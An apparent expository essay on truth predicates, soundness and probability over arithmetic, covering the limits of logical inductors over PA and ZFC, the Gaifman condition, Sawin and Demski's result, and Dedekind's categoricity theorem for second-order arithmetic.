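- "Not φ" satisfies Tr exactly when φ does not.
- "There is an x with φ(x)" satisfies Tr exactly when φ(n) does for some number n.

Logicians call these axioms compositional because they determine the truth of a sentence from the truth of simpler ones. Each axiom covers all sentences, and the soundness of PA can now be stated in a single sentence: "for every s, if PA proves s, then Tr(s)". Whether the theory proves this sentence depends on whether the induction schema also applies to formulas that contain Tr.

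If PA's induction schema doesn't cover formulas containing the truth predicate, the four truth axioms add no new theorems about numbers. This follows from results that Henryk Kotlarski, Stanisław Krajewski and Alistair Lachlan proved in 1981. In particular, the axioms don't prove that PA is sound, because that would imply Con(PA), which PA doesn't prove.

For example, let δn be the sentence "0 = 1 or 0 = 1 or … or 0 = 1", with n copies of 0 = 1. The axioms imply that δ1 does not satisfy Tr, and that δn+1 satisfies it exactly when δn does. To conclude that no δn satisfies Tr, we need induction for a formula that contains Tr. Without it, there are nonstandard models in which no δn with n standard satisfies Tr, but δc does for some nonstandard c. Then δc−1, δc−2 and so on also satisfy Tr, but counting down from c in this way never reaches a standard number.

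With induction for formulas that contain Tr, the theory proves that PA is sound. The hardest step is to show that all of PA's induction axioms are true. Suppose φ(0) satisfies Tr, and φ(n + 1) satisfies it whenever φ(n) does. By induction for the formula "φ(x) satisfies Tr", φ(n) satisfies Tr for every n. So the induction axiom for φ satisfies Tr, and the same argument covers every φ at once. The other axioms are easy to check, and the rules of inference preserve truth, so a further induction shows that every line of every proof in PA is true. Since 0 = 1 does not satisfy Tr, the theory also proves Con(PA). A logical inductor over this theory assigns limiting probability 1 to the statement that all of PA's theorems are true.

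But Tr applies only to sentences of arithmetic, and some theorems of the enlarged theory contain Tr. To state the soundness of that theory, a designer has to add another truth predicate, and then another to state the soundness of the theory that results.

The axioms also don't determine what Tr means in a nonstandard model. Krajewski showed in the 1970s that one model of arithmetic can have several incompatible truth predicates, even if all of them satisfy induction. Hamkins and Yang explain the argument, which uses Evert Beth's theorem that if axioms allow only one interpretation of a new symbol in each model, then a formula without that symbol defines it. If the axioms for Tr fixed its interpretation in every model, a formula of arithmetic would define truth, and Tarski's theorem rules that out. These predicates all agree about ordinary sentences and differ only on "sentences" of nonstandard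 length.

### Truth in N as set theory defines it

ZFC can define truth in N without a new symbol. N is a set in ZFC, and so is any collection of sentences. ZFC proves that exactly one set of sentences of arithmetic satisfies Tarski's four conditions for N, and a sentence is true in N if it belongs to that set. "Every theorem of PA is true in N" is then a theorem of ZFC, so the probabilities that an inductor over ZFC assigns to it converge to 1.

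Tarski's theorem also applies to ZFC, which cannot define truth for its own language. ZFC can still express in a single sentence that all its theorems about arithmetic are true in N. That sentence implies Con(ZFC), so ZFC does not prove it if ZFC is consistent.

ZFC also has many models, and they don't all contain the same natural numbers. If ZFC is consistent, the second incompleteness theorem implies that it has a model in which some element of N codes a ZFC proof of 0 = 1. The statement "Con(ZFC) is true in N" is false in that model, because the model's N is nonstandard.

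Hamkins and Yang prove that if ZFC is consistent, it has two models M1 and M2 with the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication, but some sentence σ of arithmetic is true in N under M1's definition of truth and false under M2's.

Hamkins and Yang begin with a countable model M1 whose natural numbers are nonstandard. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic separates the sentences that count as true in M1 from the rest. They use this to find two elements σ and τ, both codes of sentences in M1, that satisfy exactly the same formulas of arithmetic, although σ counts as true in M1 and τ as false. They then rearrange M1's natural numbers in a way that preserves addition and multiplication and moves τ to the place of σ. Applying this rearrangement to M1 produces a model M2 with the same natural numbers, addition and multiplication. In M2, σ occupies the position that τ had in M1,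 so it counts as false.

The same method gives two models with the same addition and order but different multiplication. This is possible because no formula that uses only addition defines multiplication.

Feferman held that our conception of the natural numbers is completely clear and that every arithmetical sentence therefore has a definite truth value. Hamkins and Yang object to this inference. In their view, the definiteness of truth is a further claim, because it concerns a set of sentences and not just the numbers.

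An obvious objection is that σ has nonstandard length, so nobody could write it down. Hamkins and Yang accept that every example of this kind involves nonstandard numbers, and that two models with the same numbers always agree about ordinary sentences. They answer that the objection assumes a prior notion of which numbers are standard, which itself needs justification. Roman Kossak objected instead that σ has changed its meaning, because it plays the part in M2 that τ played in M1. Hamkins and Yang respond that σ has the same symbols in the same order in both models. They also report Jim Schmerl's argument that there are pairs of models with the same numbers for which no rearrangement turns one set of truths into the other.

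The theorem affects general statements about truth, such as "Every theorem of PA is true in N". In a model of ZFC, this statement covers everything that counts as a sentence in the model, including any sentences of nonstandard length, and ZFC's axioms don't determine which of these count as true. The theorem gives no reason to think that the twin prime conjecture could change its truth value while the numbers stay the same.

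### Truth in large finite segments

Marcin Mostowski's *Truth in the Limit* (2016) replaces N with a sequence of finite structures. It starts from the idea that at any moment counting has produced only finitely many numbers, though it can always produce more. The structures are {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. In each one, addition and multiplication hold only where the result is also in the structure. A sentence is true in the limit if it is true in all of these structures from some size on.

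A program can check whether a sentence is true in any given finite segment of the natural numbers, as it can for the integers modulo 5. Arithmetic can therefore define truth in the limit with the formula "for some k, φ is true in every segment with more than k elements". A single sentence of arithmetic can also state that every theorem of a theory is true in the limit. Mostowski contrasts this with truth in N, which lies beyond every level of the arithmetical hierarchy (Σ1, Σ2 and so on).

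The two notions agree for some sentences, such as "this program halts". If the program halts, every large enough segment contains the code of its whole run, so the sentence is true in the limit. Otherwise no segment contains such a code, and the sentence is false in all of them. The two notions also agree on Goldbach's conjecture, since a counterexample would make it false in every segment large enough to contain that counterexample.

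But every segment has a largest element, so "there is a greatest number" is true in the limit. "For every number there is a larger prime" and the twin prime conjecture are both false in every segment, because nothing lies above the largest element. "The greatest number is even" alternates between true and false as the segments grow, so neither it nor its negation is true in the limit. PA proves that every number has a successor, which is false in every segment, so PA is not sound in Mostowski's sense.

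An inductor could not simply start from truth in large finite structures either. Mostowski proves that the ordinary rules of proof are complete for his notion of truth if a theory's axioms include every sentence true in all finite structures. But Boris Trakhtenbrot proved that no program can list all those sentences, so no deductive process can supply them all.

### Probability in place of truth

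In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász tried replacing the truth predicate with a symbol for probability. They developed the idea at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Garrabrant and colleagues later worked out logical induction. According to an extract in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013), a language cannot contain its own truth predicate but can contain its own "subjective probability" function.

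Their function P assigns coherent probabilities to the sentences of a language that includes a symbol for P. It satisfies a reflection principle: if P(φ) lies strictly between two fractions a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence "P(φ) lies strictly between a and b". They used a fixed-point theorem to prove that such a P exists.

To see how P avoids Tarski's contradiction, let G be a sentence that is true exactly when P(G) is below 0.5. If P(G) were 0.4, then P would give probability 1 to "P(G) is below 0.5", and hence to G, contradicting 0.4. If P(G) were 0.6, P would give G probability 0, again a contradiction. P(G) must therefore be exactly 0.5, an intermediate value that a truth predicate doesn't have. The reflection principle then guarantees that P gives probability 1 to "P(G) is between 0.49999 and 0.50001", but not to "P(G) equals 0.5".

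Logical inductors achieve something similar with computable probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an inductor learns accurate beliefs about its own current probabilities.

However, P can be right about its own probabilities and still be wrong about N. We can replace soundness with "if T proves φ, then P(φ) = 1", which every coherent P over T satisfies, even when T is PA + not Con(PA). In that case, P assigns probability 1 to the false claim that PA is inconsistent, and also to the true claim that this probability is above 0.99. We cannot get a P that is definable in arithmetic and matches N by requiring the probability of "every n has F" to be the limit of the probabilities of "0 to k have F", because *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) shows that no probability function definable in arithmetic meets that requirement.

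P's ability to describe itself is also limited. The post *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* notes that P can be certain of its own coherence while satisfying the reflection principle, which is then a fact about P that we state from outside P's language. If we write a version of the principle as a sentence in P's language, P cannot assign positive probability to the conjunction of that sentence and P's coherence.

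### What an inductor does with the new axioms

Garrabrant and colleagues' construction works for any theory whose axioms a program can list, including ZFC and theories with a truth predicate. But the incompleteness theorems apply to all of these theories, and non-dogmatism keeps the limiting probability of every independent sentence strictly between 0 and 1.

| Axioms | What they prove about PA | A sentence that stays strictly between 0 and 1 |
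|---|---|---|
| PA + "PA is Σk-sound" | Its Σk and Πk+1 theorems are true | The consistency of PA + "PA is Σk-sound" |
| PA + compositional truth axioms, without induction for Tr | Nothing beyond what PA proves | Con(PA) |
| PA + compositional truth axioms, with induction for Tr | All its theorems are true | The consistency of PA with these truth axioms |
| ZFC | All its theorems are true | Con(ZFC) |

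In each case, the limit is a distribution over models that disagree about some sentence of arithmetic. A designer can build an inductor over ZFC whose limit for Con(ZFC) is 0.01. Its limit for "every theorem of PA is true in N" is 1, because that sentence holds in every model of ZFC, including models whose N contains nonstandard elements.

The definition of truth doesn't correct the inductor's limit probability for Con(ZFC) either. For each sentence φ of arithmetic, ZFC proves that φ is equivalent to "φ is true in N", so the inductor gives both sentences the same limit probability. It gives "Con(ZFC) is true in N" a limit of 0.01 and the remaining 0.99 to models whose N contains a code for a contradiction in ZFC.

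## Learning a general statement from its instances

Every soundness axiom that a designer adds to PA leaves some further sentence undecided. A reasoner might also learn truths about N from examples. If PA is consistent, then for each standard natural number n, PA proves that n does not code a proof of 0 = 1. A reasoner that inferred Con(PA) from all these facts together would reach a true sentence that PA cannot prove, without needing a new axiom.

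Haim Gaifman's condition of 1964 turns this step into a requirement on probabilities. For every formula F(x),

P("every n has F") = the limit of P("0 to k have F") as k grows.

Equivalently, P("some n has F") is the limit of P("at least one of 0 to k has F") as k grows. With a fair coin, the probability that at least one of the first k tosses lands heads is 1 − 1/2^k. This approaches 1, so the condition correctly gives probability 1 to "some toss lands heads".

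The condition, restricted to Π1 sentences, is thirteenth on a list of 17 properties that Garrabrant and colleagues collected from earlier work on mathematical uncertainty. Their algorithm satisfies the first twelve but not the thirteenth. For example, an inductor over PA might give Con(PA) a limit probability of 0.99. For every k, it would still give "none of 0 to k codes a proof of 0 = 1" a limit probability of 1. Since these statements together cover every instance of Con(PA), the condition would require Con(PA) to have a limit probability of 1 too.

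The missing 0.01 comes from models with extra elements. As k grows, P("0 to k have F") falls towards the probability of the models in which every ordinary number has F. "Every n has F" is true only in those models where the extra elements have F too. The gap between the two is the probability that every ordinary number has F but some extra element lacks it. The Gaifman condition requires this gap to be 0 for every F. Since there are countably many formulas, with probability 1 no extra element is an exception to any formula that holds of all the ordinary numbers. Nonstandard models of true arithmetic contain no such exceptions, so the condition allows them, but their extra elements never change the truth value of a sentence.

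Conversely, *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* shows that the Gaifman condition holds if we allow only structures whose elements are exactly 0, 1, 2 and so on. In such a structure, "some n has F" is true just when at least one of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on is true. So as k grows, the probability of "at least one of 0 to k has F" rises to the probability of "some n has F", which is what the condition requires. As far as sentences are concerned, requiring the Gaifman condition is therefore equivalent to allowing only these structures.

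### From bounded sentences to all of true arithmetic

If P is coherent over PA and satisfies the Gaifman condition, then P(φ) is 1 for every sentence φ that is true in N and 0 for every sentence φ that is false in N.

The proof adds one quantifier at a time. PA proves every true bounded sentence and refutes every false one, so P is right about those. Take "some n has F", and suppose we already know P is right about F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on.

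- If "some n has F" is true, then F(k) is true for some k. P gives F(k) probability 1, and F(k) implies "some n has F", so that has probability 1 too.
- If it is false, then every F(i) has probability 0. "At least one of 0 to k has F" has probability at most 0 + 0 + … + 0, which is 0 for every k. By the Gaifman condition, "some n has F" has probability 0.

"Every n has F" is the negation of "some n lacks F", so P is right about that as well. Every sentence of arithmetic is equivalent in PA to one with finitely many quantifiers in front of a bounded formula, so finitely many of these steps reach it. (The printed proof in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* starts from Σ1 sentences, on the ground that PA proves all the true ones. The false ones already need the Gaifman condition.)

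If the twin prime conjecture is true, PA proves "there is a twin prime pair above m" for each particular m, so every finite list of these sentences has probability 1, and the condition gives the conjecture probability 1. If it is false, some m has no pair above it, and PA refutes "there is a pair between m and k" for each k. The condition then gives "there is a pair above m" probability 0, so the conjecture also has probability 0.

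The condition thus does everything that soundness axioms do. It also removes all uncertainty about arithmetic, since every sentence ends up with probability 0 or 1.

### Why no formula defines such a probability

A probability function with these values is a truth predicate in disguise, and *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses this to prove that no formula of arithmetic defines one. Suppose a formula did. More exactly, suppose arithmetic could define a function g such that g(φ, n) is a fraction within 1/2ⁿ of P(φ). Consider the formula

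for every n, g(φ, n) is within 1/2ⁿ of 1.

If φ is true in N, then P(φ) = 1 and the formula holds. If φ is false, then P(φ) = 0, so g(φ, 2) is at most 1/4. That is not within 1/4 of 1, so the formula fails. The formula therefore defines truth in N, which is impossible by Tarski's theorem. Every limit-computable function is definable in arithmetic, so no sequence of computable guesses can converge to such a P.

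Gaifman and Snir (1982), in *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness*, accepted this consequence because they did not want to model uncertainty about arithmetic. Their language adds "empirical" symbols to arithmetic, such as a predicate H(n) for "the nth toss lands heads". All their possible worlds have the same numbers, addition and multiplication, and differ only in which tosses land heads. An arithmetic sentence therefore has probability 1 if it is true in N and 0 if it is false. "The fifth toss lands heads and the twin prime conjecture is true" has probability 1/2 if the conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.

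In this setting, instances can teach a general statement. Suppose someone gives probability 1/2 to a fair coin and 1/2 to a coin with two heads. After ten heads in a row, the probability that every toss lands heads is

(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/1,024) = 1,024/1,025,

or about 0.999, and it approaches 1 as the heads continue. Someone who was certain at the start that the coin was fair would have given "every toss lands heads" probability 0, and no run of heads could have changed that. Gaifman and Snir describe giving 0 to a consistent sentence as a form of dogmatism, and they prove that less dogmatic probabilities have to be harder to define.

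They measure this difficulty only on sentences such as "toss 3 lands heads and toss 8 does not", because their probabilities determine all the others. By this measure, the fair coin counts as computable. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* objects that these sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of the numbers. Arithmetic was included in the language to state richer hypotheses, and the probabilities are undefinable for exactly those richer sentences.

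### The clash with non-dogmatism

A designer who wanted to satisfy the Gaifman condition would have to give up non-dogmatism as well as computability. If PA is consistent, the Gaifman condition requires probability 1 for Con(PA), but non-dogmatism requires less than 1. This conflict remains even if we allow functions that no program could approximate.

The philosophical defence of non-dogmatism goes back to Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that an event singled out in advance will not happen if its probability is close to zero. His principle implies that anything possible should have a positive probability. In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues (2012) state a strong version of this requirement, in which every sentence that has a model gets a positive probability. They report that the Gaifman condition contradicts the strong version but is compatible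 with a weaker one, and that the condition and the weaker version together allow a reasoner to learn general statements in the limit.

"Not Con(PA)" shows why the strong version fails in arithmetic. It has a model, but only a nonstandard one. A weaker principle could require positive probability only for sentences that are true in some structure made up of 0, 1, 2 and so on. This would not require positive probability for "Not Con(PA)", but it would still rule out a probability of 0 for "every toss lands heads". For pure arithmetic, it would require only that true sentences have positive probability, and the Gaifman condition already gives them probability 1.

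So whether non-dogmatism is a virtue here depends on what the probabilities are about. If they are about the models of PA, "not Con(PA)" describes a real possibility, and ruling it out without a proof is dogmatic. If they are about N, a positive probability for "not Con(PA)" is an error that evidence from PA cannot correct. Hutter and colleagues explicitly construct probabilities that satisfy the Gaifman condition, but Garrabrant and colleagues note that this construction has no computable approximation.

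### Keeping only what PA proves

A definable probability has to give up the Gaifman condition. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* drops that condition and keeps coherence over PA.

Some coherent functions are limit-computable. One construction goes through a list of all sentences. It accepts each sentence unless PA and the sentences already accepted refute it, and accepts the negation if they do. The accepted sentences form a complete consistent extension of PA, and the function gives them probability 1 and every other sentence probability 0. No program can determine in advance whether a refutation exists, but a program can proceed as if there is none until it finds one, and its answer for each sentence changes only finitely often.

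This function is coherent but useless for learning, because conditioning cannot change a probability of 0 or 1. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* therefore builds several extensions that start from different observations and averages them with fixed weights. The average is also limit-computable, and evidence can change the probabilities it assigns.

No program can calculate, to any desired precision, a P that is coherent over PA. If one could, it could also go through a list of all sentences and choose either φ or "not φ" at each step, keeping the probability of the conjunction of all its choices so far above 0. At least one option always does this, and a precise enough calculation will eventually confirm it for one of them. PA cannot refute any of these conjunctions, since a refuted conjunction would have probability 0. The choices would therefore form a complete consistent extension of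 PA that a program can decide, which the first incompleteness theorem rules out.

This argument also applies to a program that can only approach each probability from below. P(φ) is 1 − P(not φ), so rising lower bounds on P(not φ) give falling upper bounds on P(φ).

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* concludes that limit-computable probabilities are of no more use to finite beings than undefinable ones. Statisticians also rely on results that hold only in the limit, but they usually know how fast their estimates converge, and limit-computable probabilities come with no such guarantee. This objection applies fully to a logical inductor's limit, P∞, but less well to the prices Pn, which are computable every day and, for easily generated theorems, become accurate long before those theorems are proved. The paper ends by suggesting that computable probabilities might range over "impossible worlds",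 sets of sentences that need not be consistent. Logical inductors already use something similar, since the worlds that are plausible on an early day may violate the logical rules for quantifiers.

### Certainty about true Π1 sentences only

The full condition covers sentences with any number of quantifiers. A designer could perhaps require correct limits only for Π1 sentences. An inductor over PA already gives every false Π1 sentence a limit of 0, so it would only also need to give every true one a limit of 1.

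For a single sentence of the form "every n has F", a simple computable rule gives probabilities that converge to the right answer. On day n, the rule assigns probability 1 if all the numbers from 0 to n have F, and 0 otherwise. The probability stays at 1 if the sentence is true and drops permanently to 0 at the first counterexample if it is false. The rule is therefore right in the limit about both Goldbach's conjecture and Con(PA), whether or not the conjecture is true. However, its probabilities can be overconfident. If the smallest counterexample were 10^100, the rule would assign probability 1 to a false sentence for 10^100 days.

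A problem arises when the limits must also be coherent over PA. Suppose a computable sequence of probabilities Pn has limits P∞ that are coherent over PA and equal to 1 for every true Π1 sentence. The argument derives a contradiction using a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts.

With the oracle, a program can calculate P∞(φ) to any desired precision. To get within 0.01, it goes through the days in order. For each day n, it uses the oracle to check whether a search would halt if it looked for a later day on which the probability of φ differs from Pn(φ) by more than 0.01. Because the probabilities converge, the program eventually reaches a day n for which the search would never halt, and Pn(φ) is then within 0.01 of the limit.

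The program can then go down the list of sentences as before, always keeping the probability of its choices above 0. The result is a complete consistent extension U of PA. U contains every true Π1 sentence, because the negation of each one has probability 0. So a program A that uses the halting oracle can decide which sentences belong to U.

By Rosser's form of the incompleteness theorem, no ordinary program can decide a complete consistent extension of PA. The same reasoning works for A, because U proves every correct answer of the oracle. If a program halts, PA proves that it halts, and if it never halts, that fact is a true Π1 sentence and so belongs to U. U therefore proves the outcome of every finite calculation that uses the oracle. Let θ be a sentence that is true exactly when A answers "no" when asked whether θ belongs to U.

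- If A answers "yes", then U contains θ. But U also proves that A answers "yes", which refutes θ, so U is inconsistent.
- If A answers "no", then U proves that it does. That proves θ, so U contains θ and A's answer was wrong.

Either way we have a contradiction. This is why Garrabrant and colleagues say that no method can combine computable approximation, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's condition for Π1 sentences. The checking rule avoids the contradiction only because it assigns no probabilities to sentences with more quantifiers.

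### A true Π2 sentence with probability 0

At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin and Abram Demski studied whether relaxing coherence could keep the right limits for Π1 sentences. They found that if probabilities converge to 1 for true Π1 sentences and have some plausible coherence properties, then some short true Π2 sentences get arbitrarily low limits. MIRI's *New report* (2014) summarises this result.

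Very little coherence is enough for a result of this kind. Assume three things:

- The probabilities Pn are computable, and they converge for every sentence.
- Every true Π1 sentence has a limit of 1.
- If PA proves that φ and ψ are not both true, then P∞(φ) + P∞(ψ) is at most 1.

These assumptions don't even require every theorem to have probability 1. A designer can satisfy them by applying the checking rule to sentences written in Π1 form and assigning probability 0 to all other sentences.

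Gödel's method gives a sentence G that is equivalent in PA to

for every k above 0, there is a day n after day k with Pn(G) below 1/k.

The probabilities are computable, so G is a Π2 sentence. If G is true, Pn(G) keeps coming arbitrarily close to 0 as n grows. Since Pn(G) also converges, its limit is 0.

Suppose instead that G is false. Then for some particular k, Pn(G) is at least 1/k on every day after day k. This is a true Π1 sentence, so its probability has a limit of 1. PA proves that it is incompatible with G, so by the third assumption the limit of Pn(G) is 0. But the bound also implies that this limit is at least 1/k, which is a contradiction. So G is true, and its limit probability is 0.

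Garrabrant and colleagues describe Sawin and Demski's result as an incompatibility between computable approximation, non-dogmatism, Gaifman's condition for Π1 sentences and a very weak form of coherence. If non-dogmatism covers every sentence that PA leaves open, the incompatibility holds even without computable approximation. Con(PA) has a limit of 1, so "not Con(PA)" has a limit of 0, although PA doesn't refute it. Someone who cares about N wouldn't mind that, because "not Con(PA)" is false there. Giving G probability 0 is more serious, because G is true in N and conditioning on anything the reasoner considers possible leaves G's probability at 0.

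If PA is sound, a logical inductor over PA assigns a positive limiting probability to every true sentence, including the sentence G that refers to the inductor's own prices. The tradeoff is that it assigns a limiting probability below 1 to every true Π1 sentence that PA doesn't prove.

### Checked cases and the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that repeatedly applying a certain rule to any positive whole number eventually gives 1. The rule is to halve the number if it is even, and to triple it and add 1 if it is odd. The sequence starting from 6, for example, is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Computers have checked every starting number up to 2^68, and many people find the conjecture more credible as a result.

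Someone once asked online whether logical inductors that update on "0 to N have F" assign "every n has F" a probability that approaches 1 as N grows. The reply was that they don't, and that no alternative to logical inductors could. An inductor cannot distinguish the ordinary numbers from a nonstandard model, so it has to allow for an extra element that lacks F.

Checking cases of a conjecture does not change the limit probability that a logical inductor assigns to it. Each case that PA proves already has probability 1 in the limit, so a conjecture with a limit probability of 0.7 stays at 0.7 even after 2^68 checked cases.

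The reply first used a version of the liar paradox to show that no alternative could do better. If a method satisfied the rule and respected "not" and "if … then", it would give probability 1 to every true sentence, however many quantifiers it had. Arithmetic can describe the method and its limits, so it could express a sentence that is true exactly when the method does not give that sentence probability 1.

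As its author later saw, this argument confused two kinds of method. It rules out a definable method that gives a definite verdict on every sentence and always passes from the instances to the general statement, but not a method that answers "true", "false" or "maybe" and is never wrong. Given one such method, we can define another that answers "true" to "every n has F" whenever the first answers "true" to each of F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on.

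The first method is a program that settles bounded sentences. Its first extension settles Π1 sentences, the next settles Π2 sentences, and so on. No liar paradox arises because each method generalises from the verdicts of the previous one, not from its own. These methods correspond to the partial truth predicates and, like them, become harder to define with each added quantifier. A program can imitate the first extension in the limit by using the checking rule but, as noted in the correction, it then gives high probability to false statements until a counterexample is found.

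The corrected argument is consistent with the results on Π1 sentences. It does not rule out the original rule for Goldbach's conjecture alone, and it shows that the obstacle comes from applying the rule at every level at once. But the Collatz conjecture, as stated, is a Π2 sentence, because "n eventually reaches 1" is Σ1. The checking rule needs counterexamples that a finite calculation can recognise. If some starting number led to larger and larger numbers forever, computing those numbers would never show that the sequence fails to reach 1.

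### An inductor with a supply of true Π1 sentences

All of these obstacles assume that a program produces the probabilities without outside help, but logical induction can be modified to drop this assumption. In the original definition, the deductive process is a program, so a trader can in principle run it to get its output. The modified version gives traders that output directly, so a strategy for day n may depend on every sentence the process produced up to day n − 1. The trader's time limit is polynomial in the sum of n and the total length of those sentences.

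The original purpose of this change was to let an inductor learn from observations. Suppose a sensor produces one bit each day. We add a new predicate S to the language, and on day n the process supplies either S(n) or "not S(n)". The bits need not be predictable by any program. The algorithm for choosing prices needs only small changes, and the prices still satisfy the logical induction criterion against traders of the new kind.

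The same construction allows a deductive process that supplies true Π1 sentences about the numbers. If every true Π1 sentence eventually appears, the inductor's base theory changes from PA to T, which consists of PA and all true Π1 sentences. If PA is sound, so is T, and the limits are as follows.

| | True in N | False in N |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 and Π1 | 1 | 0 |
| Σ2 | 1 | 0 if T refutes it, otherwise strictly between 0 and 1 |
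| Π2 | 1 if T proves it, otherwise strictly between 0 and 1 | 0 |

Con(PA), Con(ZFC) and Goldbach's conjecture now have the right limit probabilities. The supplied sentences also affect the limits of sentences that are not supplied, such as the twin prime conjecture. If that conjecture is false, then "there is no twin prime pair above m" is a true Π1 sentence for some m. The process eventually supplies this sentence, and T together with it refutes the conjecture, so the conjecture's probability converges to 0. Therefore, if the limit probability is above 0, the conjecture is true.

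These limits are coherent and right about every Π1 sentence, which no computable sequence of probabilities could achieve. The contradiction with the halting oracle doesn't arise, because the daily prices now depend on the supply. The oracle can answer questions about ordinary programs, but not about the later prices of an inductor that depends on its answers.

T still leaves some true Π2 sentences undecided, such as "PA is Σ1-sound". A proof of this sentence in T would use only finitely many of the supplied sentences, which we can combine into a single true Π1 sentence π. PA + π would then prove the Σ1-soundness of PA, and therefore the consistency of PA + π. The second incompleteness theorem rules this out, because PA + π has only true axioms and is therefore consistent.

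So an inductor over T could be built to assign probability 1 to the consistency of PA and only 0.01 to its Σ1-soundness. The remaining 0.99 goes to models that agree with N on every Σ1 and Π1 sentence but contain an extra element coding a "proof" in PA of a false Σ1 "sentence" whose length is nonstandard.

No program can output all the true Π1 sentences and no false ones. If one could, we could decide whether any given program halts by running that program and waiting for it either to halt or for the sentence "this program never halts" to appear in the output. A device said to produce exactly the true Π1 sentences would be hard to check. If it output a false sentence, checking the instances one by one would eventually find a counterexample. But a sentence with no counterexample so far might still be false, and a device that left out some true sentences might never make a detectable error.

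Supplying more true sentences as axioms would move the problem to a higher level of the arithmetical hierarchy. With all true Π2 sentences as axioms, an inductor's probabilities for Σ2 and Π2 sentences would converge to their truth values, but by the same argument the Σ2-soundness of PA would remain undecided. The inductor would have all of true arithmetic only if the axioms covered every level. It would then receive each general truth as an axiom and have nothing left to infer from the instances.

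## Whether people can single out the standard numbers

A logical inductor over PA ends up spreading its probability over many models, and nothing in its input favours N. People seem able to single out N. When they ask whether PA is consistent, they want to know whether 0, 1, 2 or some later number codes a proof of 0 = 1, and they would dismiss an answer that depended on an element larger than all of these. But people learn arithmetic from finitely many lessons, and any axioms they can write down have nonstandard models, so it is unclear what makes their word "number" refer to N.

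Sher, in *The Logical Roots of Indeterminacy*, lists four things that first-order PA leaves open: whether some sentences are true, how many numbers there are, what kind of objects they are, and which object is which number. The last two do not matter here. Paul Benacerraf observed in 1965 that arithmetic works equally well whether 2 is the set {{∅}}, as in Ernst Zermelo's construction, or {∅, {∅}}, as in John von Neumann's. Two structures are isomorphic if renaming the elements of one turns it into the other, and the same sentences are true in isomorphic structures. Button and Walsh (2015), in *Structure and Categoricity*, therefore treat "the natural number structure" as a name for a whole class of isomorphic structures. To single out the standard numbers, people need a way to exclude structures that are not isomorphic to N.

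A theory is categorical if all its models are isomorphic. No first-order theory of the numbers is categorical. By the Löwenheim–Skolem theorem, if a first-order theory in a countable language has an infinite model, it has models of every infinite size. Models of different sizes cannot be isomorphic. Most proposals for singling out N therefore go beyond first-order logic.

### Induction for every set of numbers

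Richard Dedekind's treatment of the numbers, published in 1888, used induction as a single principle about sets:

for every set P, if P contains 0, and contains x′ whenever it contains x, then P contains every number.

PA's induction schema covers only the sets that some formula defines, but the second-order induction axiom covers every set. Let PA² be PA with this axiom in place of the schema. A full model of PA² is a structure that satisfies the axioms when "every set" means every set of its elements, definable or not. Dedekind proved that all full models of PA² are isomorphic.

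To see why, take two full models, A and B. Pair A's 0 with B's 0, and whenever x is paired with y, pair x′ with y′. Make no other pairs.

- A's 0 has exactly one partner, because 0 is not a successor and the rule for successors never gives it another. If x has exactly one partner, so does x′, because x is the only element whose successor is x′. The set of elements of A with exactly one partner therefore contains 0 and passes from each element to the next. By induction, it contains all of A.
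- The same argument in B shows that every element of B is the partner of exactly one element of A.

The pairing thus renames A's elements as B's. It preserves sums and products because the same step-by-step rules for + and × hold in both models. N is a full model, so every other full model is a copy of it. A nonstandard model fails the axiom when P is the set of ordinary numbers.

Yudkowsky relies on this result in two online dialogues. *Logical Pinpointing* uses second-order logic to define the numbers, and its sequel, *Standard and Nonstandard Numbers*, explains why PA's schema is not enough. The sequel starts with a structure that contains 0, 1, 2 and so on, a loop of three elements, and a chain that is infinite in both directions. First-order induction rules out the loop. Since 0 is not a successor, 0 ≠ 0‴, and if x ≠ x‴ then x′ ≠ x⁗, so no number is its own third successor. But first-order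 induction can't rule out every model with infinite chains. Yudkowsky explains that first-order logic describes how a structure looks from any one element, while second-order logic can describe how the whole structure is connected.

One of the speakers then asks what the second-order axiom means to somebody who isn't allowed to use the phrase "standard numbers". The answer is a prediction about someone who says "yes" or "no" to each element. If that person says "yes" to 0 and to the successor of everything that got a "yes", then according to the axiom they can never say "no", even if the answers are random. The first-order schema implies this only when the answers follow a rule that some formula expresses.

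If the person says "no" to 42, asking about 41, then 40, and so on will reveal a broken promise by the time the questions reach 0. Counting down from 42 reaches 0 in 42 steps, but counting down from an extra element never does, so the check would never expose a person who says "yes" to exactly the ordinary numbers. The prediction rules out such a person only if "every possible way of answering" already includes that person's way.

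### Restricted readings of "every set"

In Henkin semantics, "every set" ranges over a chosen collection of sets that may leave some out. For a nonstandard model M of PA, the collection can contain only the sets defined by formulas of arithmetic, which may include names for M's elements. Dedekind's induction axiom is then true in M, because each case of it is an instance of PA's induction schema. The set of standard numbers would be a counterexample, but it isn't in the collection. Axioms asserting that more sets exist require a larger collection, but they still have nonstandard models by the compactness theorem.

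Button and Walsh explain that Henkin's semantics treats second-order logic as a form of first-order logic with two sorts of objects, here numbers and sets. The completeness theorem therefore applies, so the usual rules prove exactly the sentences that are true in every Henkin model. An inductor over PA² is given only theorems proved by these rules. With the usual axioms about which sets exist, PA² proves Con(PA), so the inductor's limit for Con(PA) is 1. But its limit for the consistency of PA² is below 1, just as the limit for Con(ZFC) is below 1 for an inductor over ZFC.

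A deductive process cannot avoid this by listing every sentence true in all full structures. The axioms of PA² can be combined into a single sentence. Dedekind's theorem then implies that, for any sentence φ of arithmetic, either "if PA² then φ" or "if PA² then not φ" is true in all full structures. A program that produced the list could decide whether φ is true in N by waiting to see which of the two appeared, but no program can decide this for every φ.

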